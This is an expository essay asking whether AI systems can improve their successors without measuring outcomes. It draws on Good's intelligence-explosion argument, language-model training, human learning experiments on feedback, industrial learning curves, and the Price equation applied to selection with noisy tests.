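# Can a learning system improve its successors without measuring outcomes?

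## What does it mean to improve a successor, and what is a feedback loop?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, and each version is also better at producing the next. The next version is the system's successor, even if the system made only part of it. The idea was pure speculation for most of its history, but parts of it are now routine engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated, rewrite the software around them and carry out AI research. It also cites a figure from Anthropic, which reported that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

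A system that writes its successor's code needs some reason to expect the successor to be better. The obvious reason is that somebody built the successor, tried it and liked the results. It is harder to say whether any other kind of reason is enough, and how much a system could improve its successors by relying on it.

The classic argument for self-improvement comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably better than itself, since people designed it. Good argued that repeating this step would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence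 far behind. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and a little more again to reach the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

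A designer who draws up a hundred candidate machines has to know which of them are better than the one already running, and Good does not say how an ultraintelligent designer would know this. He could reply that judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so by his definition the machine far surpasses people at it too. But that does not mean it could judge designs without trying any out. Human engineers judge machines partly by building them and watching what happens, and an engineer who surpassed every human might still need some trials, even if they were fewer or cleverer.

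Good expected people to find the right parameters for the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, through "speculation, theory, and experiment". He expected the machine to learn much as a child does, from positive and negative reinforcement. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but Good declined to guess what principles they would use.

### How a language model learns

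Most current work on self-improvement concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The training program feeds the model some text and computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the probability was one half, the loss is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and at one in a thousand about 10. The program then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text. Developers also compute the loss on text held back from training.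 This validation loss helps them distinguish a model that has learned general patterns from one that has only memorised its training text.

Learning to predict text involves measuring outcomes, even though nobody grades the predictions. An outcome measure is any signal that depends on how well a result turned out. The model's result is a prediction, and the word that a person actually wrote determines how good the prediction was. So prediction error is an outcome measure, and an explicit one, because a programmer has written it down as a formula. But it is a narrow measure, since a model gets a low loss for predicting a falsehood if the author of the text wrote that falsehood.

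In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, and a person, another model or an automatic check gives the whole attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the version that uses automatic checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer sets problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, and trains the model to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio credits this method with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

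Fine-tuning and distillation are common ways to make a successor. Fine-tuning trains a model further after its main training, usually on a smaller, more selective body of text. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's loss measures how much its outputs differ from the teacher's, regardless of whether the teacher's outputs are correct.

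A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks cover only problems that fit on a test. A model might improve at every task with a checkable answer but improve little in the other abilities needed to build a successor. This logic is plainly right, but the size of the gap in practice is an empirical question.

### The four steps of an improvement loop

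To improve on the last version by trial, something has to produce a variant, evaluate it, keep or reject it, and pass on the version that survives. In a simple example, a program tunes only one setting of its successor, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, and the weights overshoot if it is too high. The current version was trained at a rate of 0.001.

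The program starts by proposing 0.002, which it may have drawn at random or worked out from a theory of learning rates; the loop runs either way. To evaluate the proposal, it trains two small models for the same time on the same text, one at each rate, and computes the validation loss of each. Suppose the old rate ends at 3.10 and the new one at 3.05. The program keeps the rate with the lower loss, so it keeps 0.002. (Training starts from random weights, so two runs at the same rate can end with different losses. If such runs usually differ by 0.04, a gain of 0.05 is weak evidence, and the program should repeat the comparison before deciding.) Finally, the program writes 0.002 into the file that sets up the next version's training. Otherwise, the next round would start from 0.001 again.

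Many systems that people call self-improving hardly have that last step. A gain improves a successor only if it lasts long enough to reach the next version, and Chen and colleagues order one large family of methods by how long the gains last. When a model drafts an answer and then corrects it, the better answer is lost once the episode ends. If a system adjusts its weights while in use, the changes may last for a session. Changes to the harness, which is the collection of prompts, tools, memory and code around a model, accumulate indefinitely.

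The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has built something close to the tuning program. According to his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) edits a training script of about 630 lines. Each training run lasts exactly five minutes, and the agent saves changes that lower the final validation loss. The agent found 20 such changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model. The larger model was a further test, because a change that lowers the loss of a small model in a five-minute run may not lower the loss of a larger one.

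Karpathy's loop has all four steps, but it is not self-improvement in the full sense. The agent improves the small model, which is not the agent's successor. A person also writes and revises the agent's instructions.

Good's argument is mostly about the first of these jobs, producing variants. It is a reason to expect that an ultraintelligent designer would produce excellent variants, but not that it could pick them out without running them.

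### What "without explicit measures of outcome" could mean

People who ask whether a system can improve its successor without explicitly measuring outcomes may mean different things, and the answer may depend on which they mean.

"Without measuring outcomes" may mean that nobody writes down a score. Suppose the tuning program releases two successors, and the company keeps running whichever one customers keep using. Nobody has defined a number to maximise, but customer use still determines which version gets successors of its own. This is implicit selection, in which information about results enters the loop without passing through a formula. Natural selection works the same way, with no stated goal.

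Or they may mean that no human labels the results. The tuning program, Karpathy's agent, and a chess program that learns from its wins and losses all meet this condition, and all of them measure outcomes explicitly. In this sense, the answer to the question is clearly yes. People still contribute indirectly, since they wrote the text on which the tuning program computes its validation loss. They usually oversee the process too. Chen and colleagues place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey in a middle category, where an automatic signal scores each change while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.

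In the remaining case, which is much stricter, no information about results enters the loop. The tuning program changes the learning rate every night, trains a successor and passes it on without testing it. Most such changes will do nothing or do harm, but some could improve the successor by luck. The program might also contain a sound rule about how learning rates should fall as models grow. It could then apply the rule to a larger successor, check nothing, and quite likely produce a better model than it would have otherwise. In that case the program uses knowledge it already has without gaining any more. If the rule stops being true at some size, the program will keep applying it, because it receives no information that would reveal the error.

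Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement leaves open whether a system can improve its successors without measuring outcomes. They say a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, with some evaluator defining "better". The evaluator sets the standard, but the loop need not check results against it. For example, a program might blindly change its successor's learning rate, and a test a year later might show that the change had helped. By that standard the successor was better all along, even though the program had no test result when it made the change. The important question is whether anything inside the loop responds to results.

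Evaluators also differ in how reliable their approval is. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" for an evaluator whose acceptance guarantees correctness, such as a proof checker, and "judge" for a trained or prompted model that scores results without such a guarantee. They rank signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. This is their reading of a young literature, in which 74% of the papers date from 2026, and a single annotator did the sorting, so it is only a reasonable first guess about where to look for real gains.

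Intrinsic signals, which a model derives from itself, are at the bottom of the ranking. They include the model's confidence and the agreement among its own answers. Good considered something close to this in a note to his 1962 essay, where he asked when a machine should reinforce itself. For a machine that sorts objects into classes, he suggested checking whether the objects in a class also share properties that the machine did not use for the sorting. If a machine groups animals by the shape of their teeth, and the animals in each group turn out to share a diet, the groups are probably meaningful. No person has told the machine what the right classes are, but it still gets new information, because the diets are further facts about the animals and could have been different. A machine that checked only its own confidence in its groups would get no such information.

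Whether the diets count as an outside check depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Salvaggio raises much the same question about the word "self" in "self-improvement", because if a model supplies the attempts and an automated checker supplies the signal, it is not obvious whether the model, the checker, or the pair improves.

### Corrective and amplifying feedback

A feedback loop exists wherever the output of a process affects what the process does next. A thermostat, the standard example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set temperature, and adjusts the heating to close the gap. If it closes half the gap in each interval, a room that is 4 degrees too cold will be 2 degrees too cold, then 1, then a half. Compound interest is also feedback, with the opposite effect. An account with £100 at 5% earns £5 in the first year. After twenty years the balance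 is about £265, and the next year's interest is about £13, because the account pays interest on earlier interest.

Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, called the two kinds deviation-counteracting and deviation-amplifying, and complained that researchers in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, had put nearly all their effort into the counteracting kind. He also insisted that in both kinds the parts of the system influence one another in a circle. In both examples, each turn of the loop multiplies a quantity by a constant. The thermostat multiplies the gap by 0.5, so the gap shrinks toward zero, while the account multiplies the balance by 1.05, so the balance grows without limit.

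In an improvement loop, corrective feedback is information about a result that changes the next attempt. The tuning program gets it by comparing validation losses. Unlike a thermostat, the program has no fixed target, and it keeps changing the learning rate as long as it finds rates that lower the loss. Amplifying feedback is an improvement that lets further improvements take less time or less compute. Suppose the new learning rate also lets each test run finish in 10% less time. A program that ran ten trials a night can now run eleven, and on average it will reach its next improvement a little sooner.

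Corrective feedback therefore affects whether successors get better, and amplifying feedback affects whether they get better faster. A system can easily have only corrective feedback. This is true of Karpathy's agent within its own loop. The small model improves but the agent stays the same, so earlier improvements don't make later ones any easier for it to find. Even with amplifying feedback, the kind of explosion Good had in mind would depend on how much harder each new gain is to find than the last.

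Maruyama illustrates the reverse case, amplification with no correction, with a large agricultural plain that is equally fertile everywhere. A farmer happens to settle at one spot. Others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, a food stand goes up next to it, and a village forms. The village makes it easier to sell produce, so more farms appear around it, and in time it grows into a city. A historian looking for the site's geographical advantage would find none. Nobody compared sites, so on a plain with good and bad spots, the same process could have built a city on a bad one.

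Maruyama borrows a related point from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, that the direction of the first push determines the direction of the changes that follow. In the same way, if the tuning program's validation text is a poor sample of what the successor will have to handle, the program will choose the wrong learning rates, and running eleven trials a night instead of ten will make it reach them sooner.

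## Do people and designs improve by repetition alone?

The tuning program that changes the learning rate every night without testing it is an example of blind repetition, because no information about results reaches the next attempt. Blind repetition seems unlikely to improve a machine, but if practice alone improves people, as the saying "practice makes perfect" suggests, perhaps a machine could also improve without checking its results.

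Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who did most to test this idea, at first believed part of it. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, describes the two laws of learning that Thorndike originally proposed. Under the law of exercise, a response becomes more firmly connected to a situation the more often it occurs there. Under the law of effect, satisfying consequences make the response more likely to recur, and uncomfortable ones make it less likely. Thorndike later dropped the law of exercise, or at least gave it a very minor place, because of his own experimental results.

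Most older experiments could not have distinguished between the two laws. *Adult Learning* (Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, 1928) collects several of them. Bair had four men toss shot into a glass sixty times a day for twenty days. Their successes rose from 32, 23, 17 and 15 on the first day to 56, 37, 48 and 42 on the last. Swift had five men keep two balls in the air with one hand. At the start they managed between one and ten tosses before failing, and after about an hour they could manage thirty or more. The reports mention no coach, but the men could see whether the shot went in or a ball dropped, so every trial combined repetition with information about results.

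### Drawing lines with eyes closed

Thorndike separated repetition from feedback. In *Human Learning* (1931), he described a task in which people closed their eyes and tried to draw a four-inch line with one quick movement, about 3,000 times over many sittings. They never saw the lines or heard how long they were, and Thorndike found no improvement. In work he had published in 1927, an experimenter said "right" or "wrong" after each line, and people did get better.

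Suppose someone in the silent version draws lines that average five inches. After two thousand lines, they have no more reason to shorten the next one than they had after the first. The silent version fails because, although the lengths may well vary from line to line, the person has no way to tell which variants to keep.

In *The Functioning of Knowledge of Results in Thorndike's Line-Drawing Experiment*, Seashore and Bavelas (1941) reanalyzed Thorndike's data and found that each person's lines grew more alike with repetition but no closer to four inches. People were apparently settling on their own idea of four inches and reproducing it more reliably, so anyone who judged their progress by consistency alone would have thought they were learning the task.

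In *An Experimental Study of Thorndike's Theory of Learning*, Trowbridge and Cason (1932) then varied what learners heard. They asked blindfolded people to draw a hundred three-inch lines. Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results* lists three of the conditions: some people heard nothing about their lines, others heard only whether each line was correct, and others heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch. In a fourth condition, the experimenter read out a nonsense syllable after each line.

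| What the learner heard after each line | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No improvement |
| A nonsense syllable | No improvement |
| Right or wrong | Improved |
| Direction and size of the error | Improved most |

The nonsense syllables rule out the explanation that people improve whenever somebody pays attention and speaks to them. The people who heard syllables got as much attention as the rest and still learned nothing about length. The gap between the last two conditions also makes sense. Someone who has just drawn a line of three and a half inches and hears "wrong" does not know whether to make the next one longer or shorter, and may well make it longer, while someone who hears "four eighths too long" knows exactly what to change.

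Researchers long disagreed about whether words like "right" teach by rewarding people or by informing them. Postman leans toward information, at least for "wrong", which he thinks may simply be a signal to replace one arbitrary guess with another. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because on either view the word depends on how long the line was.

Thorndike came to think that when a person gave a wrong answer and was told "wrong", giving the answer strengthened it more than the criticism weakened it. This would partly restore the law of exercise. Postman explains why the evidence was shaky. Thorndike assumed that if there were five possible answers, people would repeat any one of them 20% of the time by chance, but people have favourites and often repeat those anyway. Experimenters who measured the actual rate of repetition found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened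 them. Even if Thorndike was right, the effect wouldn't help anyone improve, because giving a bad answer would strengthen it just as readily as giving a good one.

*Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, a more recent paper, reports a similar result for vision. Observers had to tell apart two similar spiral patterns. Those who practiced over repeated sessions without feedback did not improve significantly, and they ended up performing well below people who had trained with feedback. This is weak evidence that they learned nothing, since the reported statistics imply only about seven observers in the group without feedback, and a small gain could easily have gone undetected.

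### Rats that learned before anyone fed them

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Tolman and Honzik's *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. The second never found food and, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, improved over the 17 days "but not by much". The third found no food until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 these rats did as well as the first group. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze, so they must have learned the layout earlier, without a reward, and started using it when they had a reason to.

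This is a problem for the view that learning requires a reward, but much less of one for the view that it requires information. A rat that turns left and meets a dead end learns where left leads. It gets that information from the maze, even though it receives no score and the fact is neither good nor bad until the rat wants to go somewhere. A rat in the position of Thorndike's subjects, who had their eyes closed, would run through the corridors without ever finding out where any of them went.

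The rats that never found food may also have had some reward. *Tell me why* attributes their small improvement to getting out of the maze, which was itself a small reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes experiments in which some rats explored a maze before any food appeared, while others only got used to being confined. It concludes that the kind of early exposure significantly affected how the rats later learned to reach the reward. One would expect this if the rats were collecting facts about a place.

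Tolman went further and argued that rats form something like a map, which would let them work out shortcuts. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of his main shortcut experiment, reports poor replicability and little evidence that rats take shortcuts. Latent learning was tested in a different experiment, though, and only requires that the rats remembered something useful about the corridors.

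So a learner can pick up knowledge before it has a goal and without anyone grading it, which could give designers of AI systems some comfort. But the rats' errors fell sharply only after food appeared in a particular place, and until then Tolman and Honzik could not have seen most of what the rats knew.

### People who detect their own errors

Skilled people often know they have made a mistake before anyone points it out. A basketball player can feel that a shot is off as it leaves the hand. If learners can judge their own attempts this way, they might not need outside feedback, or might do better with less of it.

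In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) tested the second possibility for the US Army. Soldiers on a rifle range can find out where every shot went, but on a smoky battlefield they often can't tell whether they hit the target. This mattered to the Army because soldiers who come to rely on the range's feedback may shoot well in training and badly in combat.

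Earlier experiments seemed to show that less feedback produced more lasting skill. People who heard their results on only 10% of trials did worse during practice than people who heard them every time, but better on a later test with no feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro noticed that everyone in those experiments had received results ten times, so the 10% group had practised a hundred times and the other group only ten. The 10% group's advantage might have come from the extra practice.

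Schmidt and Shapiro therefore controlled the amount of practice. They asked 48 students to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts and heard their time after each. A second group also made 102 attempts but heard their time only after every third. A third group made 34 attempts and heard their time after each, so they heard as many results as the second group.

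During practice, students who received feedback on all 102 trials made smaller errors than those who received it on every third trial. On a test without feedback two days later, the students who had received less feedback tended to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, reducing feedback improved later performance, but this experiment does not support that claim.

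The experiment does contain a little evidence for blind practice. Two groups heard their time on 34 attempts, and one of them also made 68 attempts without hearing it. On a test ten minutes after training, that group was more consistent from one movement to the next, but its average error was not significantly smaller. After two days, any difference in consistency was too small to detect. This looks much like what Seashore and Bavelas found in Thorndike's lines.

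Reid and Bolton Swafford (2020), in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*, found an advantage for less feedback. They taught rats to press two levers in order, with a signal about the result after every trial, after 67% of trials, or never. Once the signals stopped, the 67% group performed the sequence more accurately. Every rat also got food for a correct sequence and a timeout for an incorrect one on every trial, so even the group that never got signals was not practicing blind.

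In *A Closed-Loop Theory of Motor Learning* (1971), the psychologist Jack Adams proposed how people learn to detect their own errors. Early in practice, they use outside feedback to identify which movements were right, and they remember how those movements felt. Later they can compare each new movement with that memory and correct it without help. Newell (1974), in *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, tested this by withdrawing feedback at different points in practice. People who lost feedback after a few trials drifted away from the target, while people who lost it after several dozen mostly stayed as accurate as before.

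On this account, self-correction is corrective feedback with an internal check, and the accuracy of that check is limited by the outside information that went into it. Thorndike's line-drawers had some outside information too, because they had seen rulers. That is presumably why they drew lines of about the right order of length rather than two feet long, but once they had used what they knew, they had no way to learn more.

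People can sometimes improve from their own unaided judgements. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010), in *Augmented Hebbian Reweighting*, asked people to judge which way a faint pattern was tilted. When the task was hard enough that people got about 65% right, they needed feedback to improve, but when it was easier and they got about 85% right, they improved just as well without it.

One explanation is that the brain treats its own answer as correct and strengthens the visual signals that led to it. If 17 answers in 20 are right, this mostly strengthens signals that do indicate tilt, and the mistakes partly cancel out. If only 13 in 20 are right, too much of the strengthening goes to noise. The learner needs no outside feedback, though the patterns themselves are still new data. But the learner must already be good at the task, and a person with a consistent bias would presumably strengthen it. This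 explanation doesn't settle whether models that critique their own work can improve in a similar way.

Strength training is an even simpler exception. A person who lifts weights three times a week gets stronger whether or not they write down what they lifted. Repetition improves performance here without anyone checking, because muscle grows in response to load, a trait that evolved in animals that needed strength. This response is useful knowledge built into the body, but like any fixed rule, it stops helping when circumstances change. Muscle will also adapt to a bad movement that slowly injures a shoulder.

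### Feedback that does not help

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis of 607 effects from 131 papers. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate gain that would put a typical person who received feedback ahead of about 66% of the people who did not. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of cases, so we can't conclude from Trowbridge and Cason that more feedback is always better.

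Small experiments will sometimes show a loss by chance even when the true effect is positive. But Kluger and DeNisi argued that neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism could account for so many losses. They proposed that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task, and tends to hurt when it directs attention to the self. For example, a student who hears that step three of a proof is wrong knows what to fix, while one who hears that they came 28th in a class of 30 learns how they did but not what to do next.

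Feedback can also improve the wrong thing. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that procedures which raise performance during training may not improve long-term retention or the ability to use a skill in a new setting. Some procedures that make training harder lead to better results on both. A trainer who chose between methods by their scores at the end of a session could therefore choose the worse one, even if the scores accurately measured performance in that session.

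*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose snap judgements were often very good, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, so that similar situations tend to turn out in similar ways. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead mostly don't, however many years they have practised. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

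They borrowed an example of someone learning the wrong lesson from experience. A doctor early in the twentieth century believed he could tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and many of them soon fell ill. He had plenty of practice and prompt, unambiguous results, but each result increased his trust in a method that was spreading the disease. To find the mistake, he would have had to leave some of the suspected patients untouched and see whether they fell ill.

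### Redesigning a product

Engineers like to say that good design comes from iteration, which usually means building a version, revising it and building another. Jakob Nielsen measured how much this achieves in *Iterative User-Interface Design* (1993). He reported four case studies in which designers revised a user interface several times. The median gain in overall usability was 38% per revision, and 165% from the first version to the last. (Three gains of 38% in a row multiply to about 163%.)

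These gains are impressive, but they came from revision combined with user testing. Between versions, Nielsen's designers watched people try to use the interface and recorded where those users went wrong. He had no comparison group of designers who revised without watching users, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from testing and how much from revising again. Some measures got worse in some revisions because the designers had been concentrating on others, which is why Nielsen recommended going through at least three versions. A team that never tested would have had trouble noticing these setbacks.

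Later work on websites gives a better idea of how designers' ideas do when nobody has filtered them by results. A company can randomly show half its visitors the current page and half a changed one, then compare what the two groups do. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the metric they were meant to improve. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reported that another third at Microsoft made no clear difference and the remaining third made things worse. At Bing and Google, only 10% to 20% of experiments produced positive results.

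Professionals who knew the product came up with these ideas, and somebody had thought each one good enough to build. Suppose a team builds 30 such changes in a year, of which ten would raise sales by 1% each, ten would do nothing and ten would lower sales by 1% each. Shipping all 30 would leave sales almost unchanged, while testing each one and discarding the 20 that don't help would raise sales by about 10%.

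Real products are more complicated than this. The gains could outweigh the losses, in which case shipping every change would still improve the product. Tests are also imperfect, so the testing team would ship a few changes that only looked good by luck. Bing and Google are mature products whose owners had presumably made most of the easy improvements already, so ideas for a rough first version probably succeed more often. Some changes, such as fixing a button that crashes the page, are clearly worth making without an experiment.

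A team that ships without measuring each change usually gets some feedback too, from total sales and complaints. But if sales fall by 3% after a month in which the team shipped eight changes and a competitor cut its prices, the team can't tell from the total which change to undo, or whether to undo any.

Teams also dismiss good ideas. Kohavi and Thomke describe a small change to how Bing displayed ad headlines. The managers, who had the most relevant knowledge, gave it low priority, and it sat untouched for more than six months until an engineer ran a quick test. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

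### A wheel that people improved without understanding it

If experts' judgement is this unreliable, perhaps understanding matters less to improvement than people think. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*. They built a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. Participants moved the weights to make the wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, so it accelerates faster, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start.

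Participants worked in chains of five people, and each had five tries. The experimenters passed each person's last two arrangements, and the speeds those arrangements had reached, to the next person in the chain. The wheels got considerably faster along the chains. The experimenters also showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. People at the end of a chain did no better on this test than people at the start.

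So a design can improve over generations even when its designers' understanding does not. But the participants were not repeating blindly, because each saw the speed of their own wheel after every run and began with the speeds of two earlier wheels. They could improve the wheels without understanding them because they had an explicit, accurate and immediate measure of exactly the outcome the experimenters wanted. Without it, a participant who moved a weight would not have known whether to leave it there.

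In other chains, participants could also write the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. This did not produce faster wheels. People who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to concentrate on that factor and learn less about the other. Nobody had checked these theories, and they narrowed what the next person tried.

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the wheel experiment in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture*, and in their chains understanding rose along with speed. The two teams disagree about how much people learn while they improve a device, so neither experiment should be relied on too heavily by itself. But participants in both experiments could see how fast their wheels went.

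### Do factories learn by repetition?

The strongest apparent evidence for improvement by repetition comes from industry. T. P. Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) that the average labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. If the first ten aircraft took an average of 1,000 hours each, the first twenty would average 800 hours and the first forty 640. The average over the first n aircraft is therefore proportional to n^(−0.32). Researchers have since found similar curves in many other industries, though the percentage varies.

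The only input to Wright's formula is the number of aircraft built. It has no term for tests, feedback or selection, so someone might reasonably conclude that production improves through repetition alone.

The Horndal iron works in Sweden made no significant new investment for fifteen years, yet its output per hour of labour rose by about 2% a year. New machinery can't explain this rise, which Kenneth Arrow attributed to experience in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962).

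But consider what people in a factory see during an ordinary week. A fitter finds that a panel does not line up with its holes, and has to file it down. A foreman knows how many hours the last wing took, because the company has to pay for them. Inspectors reject parts and send them back, and customers return products that fail. An aircraft factory that had built 200 aircraft would have had thousands of such results, many of them in time to change the next aircraft. Total output is easy to count, so economists put it on the horizontal axis, but it also stands in for all the information that came with the output. (Some of the relationship may even run the other way, since a firm whose costs fall can cut its prices and sell more.)

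Arrow did not think repetition was enough. He held that people learn by trying to solve problems, and he cited psychologists' finding that repeating essentially the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns. He argued that performance keeps rising only if the situations people face keep changing. In his model, they change because each new machine differs from the last.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines a car factory that had just begun making new models and kept detailed records of defects as each car moved down the line. The average number of defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When a second shift of workers then started, their defect rate was roughly what the first shift's had fallen to by then. If the improvement had depended on the first shift's own experience, the new workers should have repeated the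 early mistakes. The first shift had found the problems, and most of the solutions were changes to equipment and procedures that later workers could also use.

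## How does selection produce improvement, and must the goal be stated?

People who improve wheels, web pages and cars by trial keep some changes and drop others. Biologists have an equation that accounts for what this achieves. George Price, who worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, first applied it to genes and then extended it to selection of any kind. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as:

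Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The equation compares a group of parents with their offspring. The letter z stands for any trait with a numerical value, z̄ is its average among the parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. A parent's fitness, w, measures how many offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own offspring. E means an average over all the parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of the product wz, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

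Suppose a company runs three versions of a program on equal numbers of machines. The versions get 50%, 60% and 70% of their tasks right, so the average score z is 60. Each machine running the worst version leaves no successors, each running the middle version leaves one, and each running the best leaves two, so the average fitness w is 1. The average of w times z is (0 + 60 + 140)/3, or 66.7. Subtracting 60, the product of the two averages, gives a covariance of 6.7. Because copying is imperfect, each successor scores 3 points below its parent, so the second term is −3. The average score should therefore rise by 3.7 points, and it does, since a third of the new machines score 57 and the rest score 67, which averages 63.7.

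Any change in the average must come through one of these two terms. The first is selection, where better variants leave more successors. The second, which biologists call transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring. An engineer who edits a program before passing it on works through the second term. If the edits help on average, the successors will be better even if nobody compares two versions. Random edits help only occasionally, so an engineer whose edits reliably help must already know something about which edits to make.

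Frank points out that the second term also includes outside events, such as lightning or a new source of food. If the company's machines got faster chips, its programs might score higher without any selection or any knowledge in the programs. But a system could not rely on such events to improve its successors.

The Price equation is true by definition, and some biologists think this makes it useless. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. The equation can be useful in the same way for assessing I. J. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. It can't predict whether such a machine would design better successors, but it implies that anyone who expects this should be able to point to selection,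 knowledge, or outside help.

Selection also depends on variation. Gardner notes that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. If the company keeps only its best version, every machine runs the same program, so the variance is zero and selection cannot raise the average. The copying losses continue, so the average falls by 3 points a round until new variants appear. Even with plenty of variation, progress stops if copying losses equal the gains from selection, a balance that *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes.

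### How good does the test have to be?

The company's score was perfectly accurate, which real tests rarely are. To see how much accuracy matters, suppose a designer revises one program repeatedly. Each revision changes the program's quality by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1, so about 58% of revisions do harm. That rate is pessimistic but not absurd, given how often professionals' ideas fail in online experiments.

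A designer who accepts every revision loses 0.2 per revision on average, or 20 after a hundred. A designer with a perfect test accepts only the 42% that help and gains about 0.31 per proposed revision, counting rejected ones as zero. Both designers have equally good ideas, so the whole difference comes from the test.

Now suppose the test adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the designer accepts any revision that appears to help. Write μ for the mean of the true changes and σ for their standard deviation. The measured changes have the same mean but a larger standard deviation, s, where s² = σ² + τ². The average gain per revision is:

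μΦ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)φ(μ/s)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. To derive the formula, suppose the test shows a change of m. Some of m is probably error, so the best estimate of the true change is μ + (σ²/s²)(m − μ), which is closer to μ than m is. The designer accepts the change whenever m is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(μ/s). If rejections count as zero, the average of m − μ is sφ(μ/s). Putting these into the estimate gives the formula.

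With a perfect test, s is 1 and the gain is −0.2 × 0.421 + 0.391, or 0.307. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 2, s is about 2.24 and the gain is −0.2 × 0.464 + 0.447 × 0.397, or 0.085.

| Standard deviation of the test's error | Revisions accepted | Average gain per revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect test) | 42% | +0.307 |
| 2 | 46% | +0.085 |
| 4 | 48% | about 0 |
| 5 | 48% | −0.019 |
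| No test, accept everything | 100% | −0.200 |

The first part of the formula is what the designer would get by accepting the same share of revisions at random. The second is the covariance between a revision's quality and its acceptance, so it corresponds to the selection term in Price's equation. Noise hardly changes the first part but shrinks the second, and the two cancel out when the error reaches 4.

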